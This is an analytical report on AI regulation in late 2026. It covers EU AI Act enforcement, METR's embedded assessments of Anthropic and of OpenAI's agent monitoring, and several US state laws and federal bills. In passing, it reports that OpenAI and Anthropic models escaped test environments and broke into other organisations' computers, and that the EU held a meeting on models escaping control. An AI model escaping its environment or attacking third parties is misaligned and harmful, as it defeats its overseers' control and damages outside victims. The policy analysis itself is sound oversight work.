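The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer places it on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers still use only for research, development or prototyping. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover them.

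Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around ideas such as "placing on the market". A model in a laboratory is not yet a product. The exemption also has a sensible purpose. Developers have to test whether a model can break into computers before deciding whether to release it, and the Act requires such testing for the riskiest models. A company that risks a fine whenever a test goes wrong may run fewer difficult tests, or say less about the ones that fail.

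The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the model's main training run. The text of the Act gives this some support. Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. A provider also has to tell the Commission once it knows that a model still in development will be among the most advanced, which would be odd if the Act did not apply to such models until release.

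Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the breach would be the company's failure to assess and control a risk, and the escape would be only evidence of that failure.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this exclusion helps the Commission less than it seems to, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside a laboratory. Neither company planned for its models to enter another organisation's computers.

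The Commission has the better argument about risk assessment, because Article 55 expressly mentions development and the people harmed by an escape never agreed to take part in the test. On some of the remedies, the companies' argument is stronger, because the Commission cannot sensibly order a company to withdraw or recall a model that nobody can buy. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warned that a provider can say it has shut a model down and moved to another. He suggested that regulators spell out what they could require instead, such as keeping a model off the internet until the company has fixed the problem.

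The dispute also depends on facts that the companies hold. If a model was already on sale in the EU when the company tested it, the exemption for work before release probably does not cover the test. Stan describes one of the OpenAI models as Sol, the company's flagship. This suggests that it may have been on sale, although a company can test a different version from the one it sells. The Commission should ask the companies exactly which version they used in each test and when that version first became available in Europe.

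OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach under the Act, which makes it harder to claim that the Act did not apply. But a careful company might report an incident to avoid a penalty without accepting that the Act required it to. If the Commission treated every report as a concession that the Act applied, companies would report less.

The companies could also argue that they should not be fined for the July breaches because the Commission did not gain the power to impose fines until 2 August, even though the duties already applied. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that poor risk assessment continued after 2 August, and answers to the October question about changed practices may help it do so.

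Even if the Act applies, an escape does not prove a breach, just as a single illegal image does not prove a breach of Britain's Online Safety Act. The best evidence of negligence would be what the company wrote about the risk of escape before the test, who checked the internet connection, and whether anyone had raised a concern.

Gori drew a comparison with EU product liability law, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asked whether an AI company should only have to say that it did not want the incident to happen, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it. The concept of negligence supports the second approach, since almost no company intends its model to attack a third party.

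OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Signatories commit to reassessing risks after serious incidents, reporting cyber incidents and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. The Commission could compare each company's conduct with those promises, which would be easier than first working out what a reasonable laboratory would have done. But a breach of the Code is not automatically a breach of the Act.

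### The AI Office's own sources of knowledge

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most people in that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Those skills suit the summer incidents well, but the unit also has to read replies from the world's largest AI developers, keep up its dialogues with them and prepare to evaluate their models. Politico reported in April that some AI Office officials thought the office had too few staff and too little authority to handle a major crisis.

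The Office has also appointed a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and verification of AI-enabled systems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) states that he will support model testing and evaluation. An adviser with this background can tell officials when an answer avoids the question, or when a company has tested something easier than the real risk. But he cannot read everything, and he has no more access to a company's files than the Office does.

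The Act's scientific panel adds 60 independent experts, including Abate. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control and becoming harder to monitor, according to the European Commission. The panel can help the Office decide what to ask, but most of its members have jobs elsewhere.

The whistleblower tool may do more to reduce the companies' advantage. People who work with AI providers can use it to report possible violations securely, and the AI Office promises to treat reports as confidential. Businesses that build products on a provider's model have a separate channel. An engineer can tell the Office that a document exists, what it is called and who wrote it, and the Office can then request it by name. A Cruise employee could have told California's officials what to ask for in the same way.

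Employees still have strong reasons to keep quiet. Most of the staff who know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests probably work in the United States, where EU protection against dismissal may not help them. If only three people saw a document, the company may guess who reported it, however carefully the Office protects the employee's name. The Office could make guessing harder by asking for the document as part of a wider request. It also has to check each tip, since an employee may be mistaken or have a grievance.

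These measures help the Office ask better questions, but it still needs to test the answers. The AI policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk, they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

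### The position in early December

OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the Commission. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of the two companies and could open them that month, though the decision might slip to January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". The Commission had not announced any proceedings by 6 December.

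## METR's assessments of AI companies, 2026

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. While the European Commission was sending Anthropic written questions, METR staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks, examining how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They interviewed employees and read internal data that an outsider could not normally get without legal powers. But METR had this access only because Anthropic agreed to it, and Anthropic could remove evidence from what METR published.

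### Who pays METR and who lets it in

METR relies mainly on donations and lists foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does use large amounts of free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models. A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. METR's *Updates* page records about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026, so METR does not need a fee from any company it assesses.

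METR needs a company's permission to assess it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get "employee-like access". Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise in testing advanced models, own no shares in the company and do not depend on it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff equipment and desks, and kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

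Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared evaluators like METR to the supervisors who work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges is right, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, and even a section 166 reviewer whom a British bank hires has the FCA's backing.

Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. The EU's rules for expert evaluators cover contracts, ownership and shared staff, but might not cover friendships.

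In May, METR (2026) publicly criticised Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's decision to publish this criticism suggests that it was not just trying to please its host. But because METR agreed that the risk was low, the review did not show how Anthropic would treat an assessor that thought a model too dangerous to use.

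### What each level of access can establish

METR's terms have varied between reviews. For the May review, Anthropic shared some non-public material, but METR (2026) did not consider whether the company had been right to leave such material out of its report. For a review published in October, METR used only Anthropic's internal risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after receiving the company's comments.

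| What the assessor gets | What it can establish | What it still cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary paid account | How the released model responds to prompts | What the company knew, or what unreleased models can do |
| The company's internal report | Whether the conclusions follow from the stated evidence | Whether that evidence is accurate |
| The report and selected records | Whether the report summarises those records correctly | Whether other records contradict them |
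| Broad internal data and staff interviews | Its own estimate, and which evidence the company's report left out | Whether the company has falsified or hidden data |
| Continuing access like an employee's | Whether staff follow the company's policies from month to month | Whether anyone is deliberately keeping things from it |

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the 2026 proposal for outside audits, describes four "assurance levels", from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking that would withstand an attempt to deceive the auditor. METR's work at Anthropic went much deeper than a review of documents, but it fell far short of the top level because it assumed that the company's data were genuine. An assessor could test that assumption by comparing the data with records Anthropic does not control, such as a cloud supplier's bills for computing power.

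More access does not help an assessor who lacks the time to use it. The 2025 paper on audit functions discusses internal auditors, who can at least stay at a company for years and learn where it keeps its files.

### How METR measured the speed-up

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff to the assessment between 12 August and 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's fuller list of the data, which includes the scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

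METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale so that researchers can compare models evaluated on different ones. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it doesn't account for all the uncertainty about the method. When METR analysed the data in other ways, it got estimates from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

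METR drew on its other evidence too, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is for well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Inside access to the scores of unreleased models helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models' scores made that argument hard to defend.

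METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This estimate is much less certain, because nobody can rerun the year without AI. If Anthropic now makes two years of its former progress in one, AI would account for about ten months of the extra year. At the same 80%, AI would account for only three months if the true speed-up is 1.3, and 19 months if it is 3. A regulator might reasonably do nothing about a three-month gain but act urgently on a 19-month one.

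If METR was biased on this question, it seems to have been biased against finding acceleration, though an AI company might suspect the opposite of an organization that exists to warn about dangerous AI. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that one of its researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### What Anthropic removed

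METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by explaining its redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether a finding depended significantly on what was removed. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. A table lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

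Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, because a competitor that learned how Anthropic divides its computing power between kinds of training could copy the approach, and anyone worried about the speed of AI progress should not want that. But the reason also applies to nearly all commercially valuable information, and Anthropic itself decided what to remove under it.

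METR found no bottleneck that would stop the research from speeding up further, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't check the reasoning behind METR's conclusion about where the trend is going.

METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that outsiders should not have to rely on an evaluator's judgement. Cotra accepted that they must trust the evaluator not to lie, but wanted them to see enough evidence to form their own view and to tell a good evaluator from a lenient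 one. Cotra allowed some redactions to protect trade secrets, but the assessment of Anthropic still fell well short of this standard, more through the company's choice than METR's.

### Anthropic's August risk report

The same visit let METR check what Anthropic had already told the public. In August, the company had said in a published risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

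The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

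The figure mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for AI that greatly accelerates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

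A reader who followed Milgrom's advice to be sceptical of vague claims would have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a figure close to 2. Few readers are that sceptical, and the public version did not indicate how unsure the company was.

In Anthropic's defence, its public statement matched its best estimate, and METR's range includes figures well below two. The statement's fault was omitting how close that estimate was to the threshold. A regulator with both versions could have found the omission in an afternoon without any knowledge of AI.

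Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's view. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It therefore accepted that the threshold now applied without conceding that its July models had crossed it. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, later wrote to a parliamentary committee that the company broadly agreed with the conclusions of METR's main assessment.

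### Whether anyone else can test the evidence

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full, unredacted assessment. White (2026) refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the missing information was too sensitive to provide. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

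Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne argued that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a committee. This is the better argument, because Anthropic's stated worry was that competitors would learn from the material, and a confidential copy would help them only if somebody leaked it.

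A committee only wants to understand the risk, but in a regulatory hearing, one side would use METR's findings against the other. How unfair the gaps in those findings are depends on which side is using them.

If a regulator cites the finding on acceleration against Anthropic, the company has little to complain about. It chose what to remove, has all the missing evidence, and can answer the finding by producing more of it.

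If Anthropic cites METR's view that the risk from its models was low, the regulator cannot test that view without the evidence behind it. The regulator should be free to give the view little weight until Anthropic hands over that evidence. If Anthropic refuses even when the regulator can keep the evidence confidential, it becomes reasonable to infer that the evidence would hurt Anthropic's case, because protecting it from competitors no longer explains the refusal.

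The hardest case is when a regulator uses the assessment to slow down the whole industry, because the other developers would have to respond to evidence they are not allowed to see. They would need outside advisers who could read it in confidence, as the EU allows for documents in the Commission's file.

Giving the regulator an unredacted copy would solve much of this. The regulator could check whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence, and whether Anthropic had redacted trade secrets or merely embarrassing facts. It would not have to search for the important documents, since METR's table already identifies them.

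But a copy is useful only to someone who can interpret it, and specialists who spent eleven weeks with this evidence were still unsure what it meant. Each copy also adds to the risk of theft. METR's *Updates* page lists two security incidents at METR in 2026, though METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. The risk would be lower if officials read the document at Anthropic's offices, or if it were shared only with the few who need it, as METR (2026) does with its most restricted information.

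Companies may also admit fewer assessors if whatever the assessors see goes to the government. This is a serious objection while access is voluntary, but it would be much weaker if the law required access.

An easier remedy is for the assessor to state whether the redactions mislead. METR's terms already let it disclose that a finding depends on missing evidence, but readers also need to know which way that evidence points. Suppose an assessor has eight important pieces of evidence, four alarming and four reassuring, and the company removes three of the alarming ones and one of the reassuring ones. The public version then contains one alarming fact and three reassuring ones. Every remaining sentence is true, but the overall impression is too reassuring. The assessor could correct it by stating that the full evidence is more worrying, but not by noting only that half the evidence is missing.

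Such a statement protects readers against a company that redacts selectively, but not against the assessor's own mistakes, because nobody can cross-examine METR on data it isn't allowed to describe. METR also has a reason to word the statement gently if it hopes to be invited back. It therefore works best to publish the statement and also give the full evidence to an authority that can check whether the statement is fair.

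### Who may talk to an assessor

METR also reviewed OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents. The review, published in October, reported several weaknesses. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

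Assessors rely on employees as well as files, and a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what employees may tell them. On 9 October the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

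The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can ask a researcher to work with an assessor and still forbid the researcher to pass on particular information. Whether these three broke such a rule depends on what they sent, what OpenAI had agreed to share with METR and what OpenAI's policies allowed at the time. OpenAI has the records of its investigation, so it is hard for outsiders to judge.

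The dismissals could affect METR's evidence whoever is right. An engineer who is unsure what the rules allow will probably answer METR's questions and volunteer nothing more, so METR cannot tell an engineer who has no concerns from one who is withholding them.

The company and the assessor would both benefit from agreeing in writing, before an assessment starts, which subjects are off limits, such as the details of an unfixed security flaw, and leaving employees free to discuss the rest. The assessor should choose which employees to interview and speak to them without a manager present. If an employee shares something by mistake, the assessor could return or delete it, and the company could treat the mistake differently from a leak to a competitor or a newspaper.

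Under a voluntary arrangement, though, the company still writes its own confidentiality policy and decides who has broken it. Employees are much safer talking to a regulator that can summon them to an interview, as Ofcom can, because they can tell their employer they were summoned.

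## US laws and bills on who must prove a model safe

METR can examine Anthropic's records only as long as Anthropic agrees. California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, but neither law requires a developer to give an assessor like METR access or to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would go further. They differ on whether the developer must show that its model is safe or the government must show that it is dangerous.

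### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, followed SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), SB 53 and similar bills dropped some of SB 1047's most disputed provisions, such as liability for developers.

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and describe any role outside evaluators played in it. They can leave out trade secrets and security details if they give a reason and keep the full version for five years. They must also report serious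 incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, described its approach as "trust, but verify" in his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The law relies more on trust than on verification, because it gives the state no inspectors and no access to models, and it lets the developer decide whether to hire an outside evaluator. To obtain a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, the attorney general has to sue and prove the case in court.

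In effect, each large developer sets its own burden of proof. If a developer promises in its framework not to release a model until tests have ruled out a certain danger, it breaks the law by releasing the model after an inconclusive test. If it promises only to "consider" the test results, the same release is lawful, so a cautious lawyer would recommend that wording.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing changes that removed this ban and brought it close to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. A new office will oversee them within the Department of Financial Services, the agency that penalised PricewaterhouseCoopers over its report on a bank. The state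 attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both states' definitions of a reportable incident generally require actual harm, such as death or injury. If a model escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July, the developer might not have to report a loss of control to either state unless somebody was hurt.

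### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it came from a much longer draft that critics had faulted for overriding state laws.

The July bill sorts developers into three tiers.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents |
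| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish and follow a framework; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the verifiers "independent verification organizations" and says they have access to unredacted records "at any time". A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

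Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the developer chooses and pays its verifier, much as British banks do with most skilled persons. The bill's licensing rules are meant to limit the resulting conflict of interest. A new Under Secretary of Commerce must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier shows that it reported the weakness, recommended an adequate repair and was ignored. This gives verifiers a strong reason to record unwelcome findings, but it may also lead them to list every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

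Verifiers ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. This standard is easy to meet. Suppose a developer expects its model to produce $5 billion of benefits, and the model has a one in ten chance of causing a $20 billion disaster. The expected damage is $2 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. The developer also supplies much of the evidence for its estimate of the benefits.

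The Commerce Secretary can stop a model only after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The Secretary can first issue a 45-day provisional order. Before that order is issued, the developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary must make a new finding to renew it. For both kinds of order, the Secretary must give reasons and tell the developer what it has to do to get the order lifted.

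Under the bill, a developer that disobeys an order could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anthropic had none of these protections when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have helped Anthropic, because the department gave a different reason, the risk of use by foreign military intelligence.

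The July bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Trahan has since put forward a revised version. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three that would create a full licensing system. A developer would need government approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

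The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against outsiders. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that developers would have to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, and promises them due process.

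Covering internal use matters because a model can do harm before it is released. A law that requires approval only for release would not apply to an unreleased model that escaped its test environment.

| Law or bill | Who checks the developer | Who has to prove what | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Nobody, unless the developer invites an evaluator | The state must prove a violation in court | In force |
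| RAISE Act | A state office, mainly through the developer's reports | The state must prove a violation in court | Signed; due to take effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | A licensed verifier that the developer hires | The Commerce Secretary must justify a block | July bill in committee; revised version published |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval before release | Just introduced in the Senate |
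| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The model must meet government standards | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER row shows who checks a model's safety and who must prove it under the July version of the bill, which would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, a change that Hashim and colleagues call a "remarkable shift".

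No federal proposal is likely to become law soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then would have to be reintroduced. The SAFE AI draft would let the Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Meanwhile, a White House body called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

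### An inconclusive test under two rules

Suppose a developer has tested whether its new model helps amateurs carry out a simulated cyberattack. It gave the model to 50 volunteers and only a search engine to another 50. Fourteen (28%) succeeded with the model and nine (18%) without it. With so few volunteers, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 6 percentage points in the success rate to a rise of 26. The developer wants to release the model, and officials consider a rise of more than 10 points unacceptable.

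The data from the hundred volunteers are consistent with both no rise and a rise of 26 points, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If the law requires prior approval, the developer has to show that the rise is below 10 points. It can't, so the release is delayed. If the law relies on enforcement after release, the regulator has to show that the rise is above 10 points. It can't, so the developer sells the model.

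Now suppose 100 models have test results like these, and ten of the models really are dangerous.

| | Prior approval | Enforcement after release |
|---|---|---|
| 90 safe models | Wait unnecessarily | On sale |
| 10 dangerous models | Kept off the market | On sale until the regulator can prove the danger |

Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous and waiting for approval costs $50 million for each safe model. Prior approval then wastes $4.5 billion on the 90 safe models. It is still the better rule if each dangerous model would do more than $450 million of damage on average before the regulator could stop it. A model with an even chance of causing a $1 billion incident would exceed that threshold, since its expected damage is $500 million. But if only one model in 100 is dangerous, the threshold rises to nearly $5 billion. The right rule depends heavily on how common dangerous models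 are, and developers know more about that than anyone else.

Neither mistake has to be permanent. A trial with about 1,100 volunteers would cut the margin of error from 16 points to 5, which is enough to clear a model that has no effect. Under prior approval, the developer has a strong reason to pay for that trial. Under later enforcement, the regulator may have to run it, and the developer gains little by helping. Selling the model also produces evidence, because the developer's logs show what real users ask for. But the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, so the regulator will not hear about some of the worst results.

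Prior approval has its own bias, because it gives officials a reason to keep asking for another test. An official who approves a dangerous model may have to explain the decision to Congress, while one who holds back a safe model for six months will probably hear only from its developer.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which are already law, would let the developer release the model if it described the test honestly and its own framework allowed the release. The July FRONTIER bill probably would too. The Secretary might block the model for 45 days with a provisional order, but that is little time to recruit 1,100 volunteers. If the evidence was still inconclusive at the hearing, the Secretary would lose. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would have to wait for approval before releasing the model.

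The outcome under the SAFE AI Act would depend on how the government words its standards. A standard that requires the developer to rule out a rise of more than 10 points would keep this model off the market, while one that requires only that evaluators not find such a rise would let it through. Maloy's view that developers should "be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use suggests the first standard. Congress could settle this by stating in the Act which side loses when a test is inconclusive.

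### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic has made two proposals. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit the models to independent evaluation and keep them secure, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026).

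Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably have made it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

Dario Amodei went further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies, and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

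A law requiring outside testing and resident evaluators would make Anthropic's voluntary arrangement with METR a legal duty for Anthropic and its competitors. The idea has support in Congress from Schiff (2026), whose *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. How much the monitors would achieve depends partly on who appoints them and whether the company can redact what they publish, as Anthropic could with METR.

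Blocking training is harder to do fairly than blocking a release, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The government would have to rely on the developer's plans and forecasts and on the behaviour of earlier models. The developer would have an even greater advantage in information, and an even stronger complaint if officials guessed wrong. The SAFE AI draft offers a more practical approach. It would let CAISI make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources they put into development. Officials can check a company's computing power more easily than they can judge how dangerous an untrained model would be.

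David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage, often at the expense of smaller competitors. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic would help write rules that it can easily afford to follow. OpenAI, another leading developer, also once openly advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

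Regulatory capture can also produce weak rules. Hashim's complaint about the October draft is closer to this, since he thought the draft could forestall stronger regulation. Amodei's November plan fits Sacks's accusation less well. A wait of 60 to 90 days would most hurt whichever company has the strongest model and give its rivals time to catch up. The power to block training would also apply to Anthropic, which lost two products for 19 days in June under a much less careful procedure. Congress can reduce the danger of capture by having the government choose the evaluators and set the tests.

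### Small developers, trade secrets and agency expertise

A fixed cost is a heavier burden on a smaller company. If an annual audit and its paperwork cost $10 million, the total over three years would be $30 million. That would be 3% of the $1 billion spent on AI by a developer that has just entered the July FRONTIER bill's "large" tier, but 0.3% for a developer that has spent $10 billion.

The sponsors reply that the bill leaves small companies alone. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said it focused on "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The audit and verifier requirements do exempt small companies. But the lowest tier has no minimum revenue, so a start-up that trained a large enough model would still have to publish reports and disclose incidents, though these duties cost much less.

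The bill could also miss a dangerous developer. The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but cannot lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law will gradually cover fewer of them, and only Congress can correct this.

Industry groups also worry about trade secrets. Patrick Hedger of the technology trade association NetChoice said the audits and data-sharing rules in the FRONTIER Act's longer predecessor could put trade secrets and private records at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill lets developers redact their public reports and requires the Under Secretary to set up a secure way to submit sensitive reports. But verifiers can hire subcontractors, so several firms might hold a developer's secrets at once unless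 they had to read the most sensitive records on the developer's own computers. Hedger's objection is a good reason to limit copying, though it does little to justify keeping verifiers out.

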